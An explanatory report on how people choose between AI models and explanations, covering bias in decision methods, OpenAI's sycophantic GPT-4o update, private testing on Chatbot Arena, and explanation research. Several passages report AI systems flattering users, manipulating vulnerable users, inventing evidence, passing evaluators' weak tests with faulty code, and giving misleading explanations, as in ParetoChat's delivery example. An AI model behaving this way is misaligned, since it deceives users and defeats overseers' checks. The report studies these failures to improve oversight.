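In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) compared a free search with the Zionts–Wallenius method on a problem with three objectives. The starting point influenced people's final solutions with the Zionts–Wallenius method, but had no significant effect in the free search. They suggest that the structure of a method determines how strongly it anchors people. This seems plausible, because each answer in the Zionts–Wallenius method permanently rules out some weights, while someone in a free search can undo an early move. But the free search may also have an anchoring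 effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

Anchoring can also enter before anyone compares options. A common way to measure preferences is to ask which level of an objective is worth halfway between two others. For example, an analyst might ask what percentage of returning patients a model would have to catch to give half the benefit of going from 30% to 40%. The analyst usually suggests a starting number. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this procedure with 320 people and found that the suggested number could change their answers and, as a result, the overall value of the options. Countering one anchor with another reduced the effect, as did suggesting no number.

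The order of the questions matters too. In the Even Swaps method, an analyst changes an option on one objective and asks what change on another would exactly offset it. Repeating this makes the options equal on one objective after another, until they differ on only one and the choice is obvious. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) found that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices.

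They attribute this partly to *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose Model V catches 36% of returning patients with a gap of 7 points, Model W catches 34.5% with a gap of 3, and both use the same number of inputs. The committee believes that narrowing the gap by 4 points is worth exactly as much as catching another 1.5% of returning patients, so the models are tied. If it weights losses 20% too heavily, it will prefer whichever model the analyst's question treats as the starting point.

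| Question | Unbiased answer | Biased answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If V's gap fell to 3, how many points of patients caught would you give up? | 1.5 | 1.25 | V wins, 34.75% to 34.5% |
| If W's gap rose to 7, how many more points would it have to catch? | 1.5 | 1.8 | W wins, 36.3% to 36% |

The other cause is that people give extra weight to the objective in which they state their answers. Both questions ask for an answer in patients caught, so this bias favours V, which catches more. The bias in one answer may do little harm, but biases that favour the same model can add up over a sequence of swaps.

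### Stopping early

The students in Korhonen and colleagues' study stopped after an average of 1.9 rounds when choosing a washing machine and 2.3 when choosing a home. Even in so few rounds, 32% contradicted an earlier choice at least once with the washing machines, and 18% did with the homes. Two of the three researchers suspected that these students hadn't taken the task seriously, so they tried it themselves, and they also contradicted their earlier choices.

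Most of the contradictions were mild. In 21 of the 23 washing-machine cases, a student passed over a machine when it first appeared and picked it later. The student may have been learning, or may have been indifferent between two machines.

Korhonen and colleagues attribute both the contradictions and the early stopping to loss aversion. If two options are each one point better than the other on a different objective, and a loss counts 20% more than a gain, then switching from either one to the other means a gain of 1 and a loss that feels like 1.2. People therefore stay with whichever option they saw first, and feel satisfied with it.

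The evidence for this explanation is modest. Of the 45 students who completed enough rounds with the homes, 39 made choices that fitted a simple model in which losses count at least as much as gains. But 19 of those students made choices that also fitted a model with no loss aversion, and it is easy to fit a model to a few choices per person. Ceyhan reports that Korhonen and Wallenius later listed satisfaction and tiredness as other possible reasons for stopping early.

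If the hospital's committee is likely to stop after two rounds, the first model it sees strongly affects which one it chooses. An analyst who wanted the committee to choose Model F could start with that model.

### Comparing methods with real people

Afsar and colleagues had 164 business students balance economic, environmental and social objectives. Of these, 64 used E-NAUTILUS, 44 used NIMBUS and 56 used a reference-point method. The students rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

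| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| Had to work hard | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.60 |
| Thought their solution was the best | 4.33 | 5.05 | 4.28 |
| Were satisfied with their solution | 5.14 | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Restarted from the beginning | 9.4% | 43.2% | 18% |

The E-NAUTILUS users felt the least tired, although they spent the longest on the task, about 16 minutes compared with 14 for the others. All of them reached the fourth round, compared with about 55% of NIMBUS users and 64% of reference-point users. Some of this persistence comes from the design, because E-NAUTILUS sets the number of rounds in advance. Afsar and colleagues suggest using E-NAUTILUS to explore and then switching to NIMBUS to refine the choice, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

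Most students in every group said they stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution: 78% with E-NAUTILUS, 91% with NIMBUS and 71% with the reference-point method. Loss aversion would produce the same answer, since it makes the current option feel satisfactory.

Afsar and colleagues did not analyse how good the final solutions were. The NIMBUS users may have been more confident because they chose better, or because adjusting a solution by hand made them feel that it was theirs. A hospital that used these ratings to pick a method would be picking the one that leaves people most convinced.

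In a study closer to the hospital's problem, *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), people chose among models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The models traded off total errors against the difference in errors between Black and white defendants. Reducing that difference from 158 cases to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. The participants, recruited online, came to understand the trade-offs better, but they chose very different models. Almost half changed how much they said they trusted prediction algorithms, some upwards and some downwards. The hospital's choice may therefore depend as much on who sits on the committee as on which method they use.

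### Consistent choices based on wrong facts

These experiments mainly study preferences. They examine whether people contradict themselves, whether irrelevant features of the procedure sway them, and how they feel about the result. Persuasion is a different problem because a persuaded overseer is mistaken about the models. A committee can weigh its objectives consistently and still choose badly if one of them does not measure what the committee thinks it does.

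Suppose the analysts had also trained Model M, which catches 34% of returning patients, has a gap of 8 points and uses 28 inputs. J is better on all three, so M is not on the front. The committee then adds a fourth objective, the doctors' rating of how sensible each feature list looks, because it believes that sensible lists describe their models correctly. M scores 9 out of 10 and no other model scores above 7. M is now on the front, and a committee that gives the rating a lot of weight may choose it whatever starting point and method it uses.

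There is little reason to trust such a rating. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' fraud study, the usual measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations reviewers found clear. Removing the inconsistencies from the committee's choice would only make it pick M more reliably, just as averaging out the noise made the results worse in the trade-off pool.

The committee should therefore leave any proxy for accuracy or faithfulness off the Pareto front unless someone has checked it against an outside measure.

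### Showing only part of the front

When a front is too large to show in full, someone must choose which models the committee sees. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three rules for this choice. Suppose the display has room for only two of the hospital's six models, and each objective is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What it does | Models shown |
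|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Makes the two most similar models on display as different as possible | F and K |
| Coverage | Keeps every hidden model as close as possible to one on display | G and J |
| Directed coverage | Like coverage, but counts only the objectives on which the hidden model is better | H and J |

All three rules are reasonable, and each produces a different pair. None of the pairs includes L, the model that treats the two age groups most equally, so a committee that cares most about fairness might never learn that a gap of 2 points was possible.

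Under uniformity or coverage, improving a model can also remove it from the display, because the improvement may bring it closer to another model already there. Boehmer and Wittmann devised directed coverage partly to avoid this, and they prove that a displayed model keeps its place under that rule if it improves. In their experiments, the choice of rule had a decisive effect on which models appeared, and directed coverage selected models that performed slightly better overall.

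The hospital should choose the display rule before it computes the front, just as it fixes its other rules in advance. It should also show the best available value for each objective and let the committee call up any hidden model. Otherwise an analyst could steer the committee's choice by changing the display rule, without altering any model.

### Asking for options in ordinary language

Ceyhan works for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose managers may not want to set reference points or classify objectives. ParetoChat, released in October 2026, lets them type requests such as "find a solution between 2 and 3". A language model turns the request into weights, targets or priorities. Conventional software then finds an option, and a language model explains the result.

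To test ParetoChat, Ceyhan had another language model play the decision maker. This simulated user tried to find the best option in problems such as filling a bag of limited capacity with items that score differently on several objectives. It had no description of its own preferences, but a tool gave it a score for each option it saw. The simulated user looked at 5 to 7 options on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with NIMBUS and a reference-point method.

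The results were less consistent. When preferences followed a weighted sum, ParetoChat found the best option in 15 of 30 runs of the two-objective bag problem, against 22 for NIMBUS and 7 for the reference-point method. With four objectives, it succeeded in 5 runs, against 3 for NIMBUS and 14 for the reference-point method. When preferences took a curved form, ParetoChat had the lowest average quality on every type of problem. With three objectives and weighted-sum preferences, telling the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds raised the number of successes from 1 to 9, but nearly doubled the number of options viewed.

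ParetoChat can also misread a request. On past data from one city, a user asked three times for the smallest possible delivery delay, and each time the system only gave delay a large weight. It put delay strictly first only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", the technical name for ranking objectives in strict order. Users who know that term have little need for a chat interface. The lexicographic solution was no faster than the previous one and had a longer pickup delay.

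Ceyhan's example of a successful conversation contains a subtler problem. A user asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes and received an option that took 34 minutes and cost €25,000. ParetoChat described this as the result of searching for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes, but there was an option that took exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. Ceyhan explains that the system avoided it because the user had earlier asked for a balanced solution. The user may have wanted the cheaper option, but anyone reading ParetoChat's explanation could reasonably conclude that 34 minutes was the fastest delivery available.

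The simulation could not have tested whether such explanations mislead people, because the simulated user received a correct score for every option, so persuasive wording could not make a poor option look better than it was. A human overseer has no such scores and sees each option alongside a fluent explanation of why it suits the request.

ParetoChat shows the weights and targets it used and keeps a log, so users can correct it. Ceyhan rightly calls these safeguards necessary, though they help most when users understand the numbers. The hospital could also have the software print the best value for each objective beside every answer, without passing those values through the language model. The user in the example would then have seen that 30 minutes was possible.

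### Remedies

*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) proposes arranging the questions so that people's biases cancel out, instead of training people out of them. One technique is to compare every option with a hypothetical option in the middle. In the example of Models V and W, the analyst could adjust both to a gap of 5 points. V then loses slightly too little and W gains slightly too much, giving 35.38% and 35.40%. The difference shrinks from at least 0.25 points to about 0.03.

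They also suggest asking people to state every answer in terms of an extra objective on which all the options are equal, such as hours of staff training. People will still overweight that objective, but this shrinks the value of the other objectives in the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The analyst can also rotate the option used as the reference point, so that the same one doesn't benefit every time, or remove the accumulated bias by dropping the weakest options and starting again.

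*A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, a presentation by the same researchers, reports how often simulated decision makers with these biases reached the same result as unbiased ones would have.

| Version of Even Swaps | Same result as without bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with one fixed reference option | 86% |
| Imaginary reference option | 92% |
| Imaginary reference option and extra objective | 94% |
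| Extra objective, rotating reference option and restarts | 93% |
| Extra objective, imaginary reference option and restarts | 98% |

The last version needs about twice as many questions as the others, which is a lot for people who tend to stop early. The simulation never tested rotation or restarts alone, so it can't show how much either contributes. The simulated people had exactly the biases the techniques were designed to cancel, plus random errors in half of the settings. Real committees also get tired, argue and change their minds. Sun and colleagues' remedies worked on real people, although in a narrower task.

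Korhonen and colleagues recommend using several starting points. The hospital could split its committee in two, start one half at F and the other at K, and compare the results. Hämäläinen and Lahtinen also recommend several independent modelling processes in *Path Dependence in Systems Analysis*, since the outcome may also depend on the team, how it frames the problem, and hidden motives. Separate groups are better than one group starting twice, because people remember what they chose and may want to look consistent.

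If the hospital has only one committee, that committee can choose again after a few weeks, with a new starting point and new labels on the models. A committee choosing at random among six models would pick the same one twice 17% of the time. A committee that picks its favourite 70% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random among the other five, would still pick the same model twice only 51% of the time. A different second choice is therefore weak evidence that the procedure misled anyone. But it suggests that the committee has no strong preference between the two models, in which case the committee can apply the tie-break in its plan.

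If the committee chooses the same model twice, that suggests the starting point and the order of the questions did not determine its choice. It is not evidence that the committee has its facts right, because doctors who liked M's feature list the first time will probably like it again.

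## Choosing between models by human judgement

Thousands of users can all be wrong to like a model, just as a committee can. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o largely because the users who tried it liked it. Three days after finishing the release, the company began to withdraw it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before a release. Offline evaluations score a model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and so on. Safety evaluations mostly test for harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

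The offline evaluations of OpenAI's April update generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so it could not check that impression against a measurement. It released the update because of the positive signals from users. By the Sunday after the release, it could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

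*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later described the versions the company had compared, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe. The company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

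The two accounts disagree about how specific that objection was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company overrode a diagnosis it could have tested easily by giving HH some bad ideas and counting how many it praised. A user did roughly this after the release by proposing a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

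### What training did and what the choice did

Much of the flattery came from training. OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers on several reward signals and adjusting the model towards answers that rate highly. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

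HH did better than the other finalists in the A/B test, which gave OpenAI a reason to release it instead of keeping the existing model. Outsiders cannot tell how much this choice added to the sycophancy, because the company has not published how sycophantic the other finalists were. But the version it went back to, a March release called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The problem therefore began before OpenAI chose HH, and another finalist might have been only a little less sycophantic.

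The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups again. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and expert testers object to 60% of the sycophantic ones and 20% of the rest. An objection then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 25%. If users like sycophantic updates as often as sound ones, a good A/B result leaves that chance at 25%, because it shows only that users will like the update, which the testers had not disputed.

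Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 people on the new model would include about seven such users. If the model doubled that number to 14, the increase could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so the decision to release it can't account for most of these cases.

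### After the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

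The company had better tests by then, but it still had a commercial reason to prefer models that people return to. Return visits don't reliably show that a model benefits people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even then a company would be wrong to count their visits as approval.

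### Twenty-seven private entries

Developers can also test their models on the public. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

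Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were privately testing many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then made one model public, in second place. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competing developer. The site's operators deny favouring anyone and say that any developer may test as many versions as the system can handle.

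To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of versions grew. With 20 versions, the top score was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the gain at about 100 points with only 10 versions. The two figures can't describe the same family, because the formula for the best of N candidates implies a standard deviation of about 27 points for the first and about 65 for the second.

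This supports the main complaint in the reply from Arena's operators, that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a random error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high.

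Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer who sees both scores can still publish the higher one. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version.

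### Luck and style

A score that is high by luck tends to fall when new people vote. If 3,000 private votes overrate a model by 11 points by chance, then after another 3,000 votes the model will be overrated by about 5.5 points on average if the site pools all the votes, and by zero on average if it counts only the new ones. But more votes won't lower a score that is high because voters like the model's confident tone or flattery.

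The operators don't regard this as a fault. They say a benchmark should help developers find their best models, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder they call it "a positive thing" if private tests help a developer suit the preferences of millions of people. Their argument is reasonable for a model meant to be pleasant company, but much weaker for one that people ask about medicines, because voters often can't tell which answer is correct.

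Meta's Llama 4 entry illustrates the effect of style. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the publicly released version to the site.

Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer can gain by fitting a model to Arena. They trained three copies of one model on different mixtures of data and compared them with a rival model on 500 requests taken from the site.

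| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the rival | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The operators object that a language model judged these contests, so the results are weak evidence about human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain. The model may also have improved at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, which a knowledge test would not measure. Still, a developer who looked only at the wins would greatly overestimate how broadly the model had improved.

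The site can correct for some kinds of appeal, such as style, by adding a term for the feature to the Bradley–Terry model, estimating how much it sways votes, and removing its effect from the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections in May 2026, for votes collected inside ongoing chats. Voters there tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The method works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it can overcorrect, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for a good reason.

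### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, say, three private versions at once. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, require neither. Developers may test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and withdraw a version during testing, but they cannot stop the test of a model that is already public.

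Since September 2025, the site has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and it keeps the mark until the model receives enough new votes. The rules set no specific number. In 2025 the operators had proposed 2,000 votes, but only for developers who had tested more than ten models at once, so the mark now covers more cases. A developer that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the rules, keeps private testing and the preliminary mark.

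These rules reduce the effect of luck and make it harder to publish one model's score under another's name. A developer can still pick the most pleasing of 27 versions, and readers of the leaderboard cannot tell that it did.

### Models trained on human approval

Before the GPT-4o episode, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people, or a program imitating them, rate the model's outputs. The study used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs.

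For the questions, the researchers took rewards from either a program that imitated people who had judged similar arguments or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. They then asked 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

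| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. They learned to invent more believable evidence, to argue consistently for wrong answers, and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58%, and its code was clearer, so its error was easy to find.

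As a control, the researchers trained models to be correct, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than in the main experiment. So the larger rise in the main experiment came from its reward, rather than from this kind of training in general. The control was imperfect for the question-answering task, because the reward did not encourage good arguments and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

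An overseer who chose between the untrained and approval-trained versions by evaluators' approval would have picked the approval-trained one in all three settings. That choice would have made little difference to accuracy, but evaluators would have missed more of the remaining errors.

Two later experiments more closely resemble selection by user votes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. This manipulation would barely show up in an average over all users.

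In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. After discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran would have counted these last three effects in the model's favour.

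### When explanations helped people choose

The best evidence that people can choose well between models comes from a case where the worse model had the higher test score. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. For text, LIME lists the few words that most affected the prediction.

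Researchers trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the raw posts and picked up accidental clues, such as words in the message headers. The second learned from posts after the researchers had removed words that would not help with text from other sources. The first was more accurate on held-back posts from the same source (94% against 89%) but less accurate on web pages from other sources (57% against 69%). The researchers then showed explanations from both classifiers to non-experts in machine learning, recruited online, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Between 68% and 89% picked the second, depending on the explanation method and how the researchers chose the examples.

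This is a real success, since an automatic rule that chose the higher test score would have picked the worse classifier. But the conditions were favourable. The two classifiers differed by 12 points on the measure that mattered, and the researchers had built the better one by removing the silly words, so it also used more sensible ones. Participants also needed no special knowledge to see that a header word has nothing to do with religion.

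Later tests removed some of these advantages. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people image classifiers, some of them defective, and highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction. People failed to identify the defective models from the highlights and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues examined models that had learned to use an accidental clue. The explanations did little to expose the clue when users did not already know what to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a clue that the model wasn't using.

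Like the header words, the hospital's record number is an obvious fault that any doctor can spot. A subtler fault, such as a blood test that staff order only for patients they already expect to return, would look sensible on a feature list. The committee should therefore use explanations to look for faults it can name, and give a model little credit just because its list looks sensible.

### Votes, impressions and outcomes

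User votes are good evidence about what users can judge immediately, such as whether an answer is readable, polite and on topic. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Votes are poor evidence about correctness when checking an answer takes longer than voting on it, about harm that appears weeks later, and about any quality developers have already trained the model to win votes on.

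Experts can notice a fault that nobody has built a test for, as happened with HH. Their impressions are most useful when they have time to probe the model and can say what is wrong with it. But experts have tastes too, and a fluent model can fool them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model trained on approval may be fooled just as their evaluators were.

Task outcomes, such as whether a program runs or a patient returns, don't depend on how convincing the model sounds, but they can still measure the wrong thing. In June 2026 the Arena site launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished files or have to retry. One of its scores measured whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that got things right the first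 time earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September. People also can't tell from past outcomes whether next month's data will be different, as the accidental clues in the LIME experiment showed.

When these kinds of evidence disagree, averaging them into one score would hide the disagreement. It is better to find out what caused it.

| Disagreement | Likely reasons | What to do before choosing |
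|---|---|---|
| Users like the model, experts are uneasy | A pleasing style, or experts with different tastes | Ask the experts to name the fault, then build a test for it |
| Users like the model, but it does no better on tasks | A pleasing style, or tasks that omit something users value | Have someone check a sample of the winning answers without a time limit |
| The model does better on tasks, but users dislike it | A cold tone, or answers that are hard to use | Change the tone and run both tests again |
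| Outcomes are good, but an expert expects failure | Future cases that differ from past ones | Ask what will change, and test on cases where it already has |

If the objection concerns serious harm, the developer should keep the old model while it runs the extra test. In the invented example above, an objection meant a 25% chance that the update was sycophantic. With hundreds of millions of users, that risk justifies a delay of a week or two to check. If the objection is a minor complaint about tone, the developer could reasonably release the model to a few volunteers and monitor the results.

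The GPT-4o case doesn't show how often expert unease is justified. It became famous because the experts were right and the company overruled them. If OpenAI overruled similar objections to updates that turned out fine, nobody would have written about it. A developer could measure this by recording each objection and the predicted fault before release, then checking a few months later whether the fault appeared.

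## Choosing between explanations

Developers can find out later whether an objection to a model was right, but they can seldom test an explanation this way. The hospital's doctors can't learn whether a feature list described the model correctly by seeing whether a patient returns, so anyone choosing between two lists tends to rely on other criteria.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree if they picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite effects. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan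 denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these complaints into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Signed rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank and direction in both. Two lists of five that share four features have a feature agreement of 0.8, but if only one of the four matches in rank and direction, their signed rank agreement is 0.2. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a signed rank agreement below 0.1.

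Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each to see how people choose when explanations conflict. The two explanations in each pair were for the same prediction by a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk. Participants who saw a disagreement could pick either explanation or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0% of the disagreements that involved that method.

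Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 33% concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to decide, so the paper's figure of 86% for people with arbitrary rules or no answer represents 12 people. The other two suggested measuring fidelity.

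Theory can guarantee that an explanation method computes a certain quantity correctly, but not that the overseer needs that quantity. Suppose a model adds 5 percentage points of risk for each prior admission, up to four, and a patient has had six. A gradient method measures how the prediction responds to a small change in a feature, so it gives prior admissions no importance. SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction, so it gives them a lot. Both results are correct. A doctor needs the gradient to know whether one more admission would matter, and SHAP to know why this patient's risk is high.

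Choosing explanations by intuition fails when the model itself relies on something odd. Suppose doctors are reviewing 100 models, of which 80 rely on sensible features and 20 rely on something odd, such as a record number. For each model, the doctors see two lists of the features it supposedly uses, one faithful and one that always looks sensible, and they choose the more sensible list. This does little harm with the 80 sound models, but the doctors choose the wrong list for all 20 flawed ones, which are the models for which they most need an explanation.

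### When people see only one explanation

Most experiments on persuasive explanations show each person at most one explanation. They measure how an explanation changes a reader's beliefs or decisions, but not which of several explanations the reader would choose.

The misleading explanation that made people 9.8 times more likely to trust a model came from a deliberate search. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) began with a classifier that explicitly used race and gender to rate defendants. Their software then looked for a short set of rules that reproduced the classifier's predictions, left out race and gender, and included features users wanted to see, such as earlier jail terms. Herman would call this a persuasive strategy, though it need not reduce fidelity.

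Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. In their example, two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. Users accept x₁ but would forbid x₂. The classifier predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and an explanation with the rule x₁ ≥ 0 matches every prediction.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of claims about the world. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "Definitely False" to "Definitely True" (11,780 observations). After each rating, they saw an AI system's feedback and could revise their answer. Some people saw only a verdict, and others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called true statements false or false ones true.

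Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than either deceptive verdicts alone or honest explanations. The comparison with honest explanations is hard to interpret, because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to shift their beliefs when honest feedback agrees with them. The comparison with deceptive verdicts avoids this problem, since both push people in the same wrong direction. Participants found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, which offers some protection, but not against valid arguments from false premises.

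Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. They divided 320 participants into eight groups of 40. Each group did one of the two tasks and saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

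The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive wording would lower accuracy and make people follow the AI more. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the AI's prediction alone, but the increase was only marginally significant with mild persuasion and not significant with extreme persuasion. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. Banning persuasive wording from explanations would therefore not be enough to prevent overreliance.

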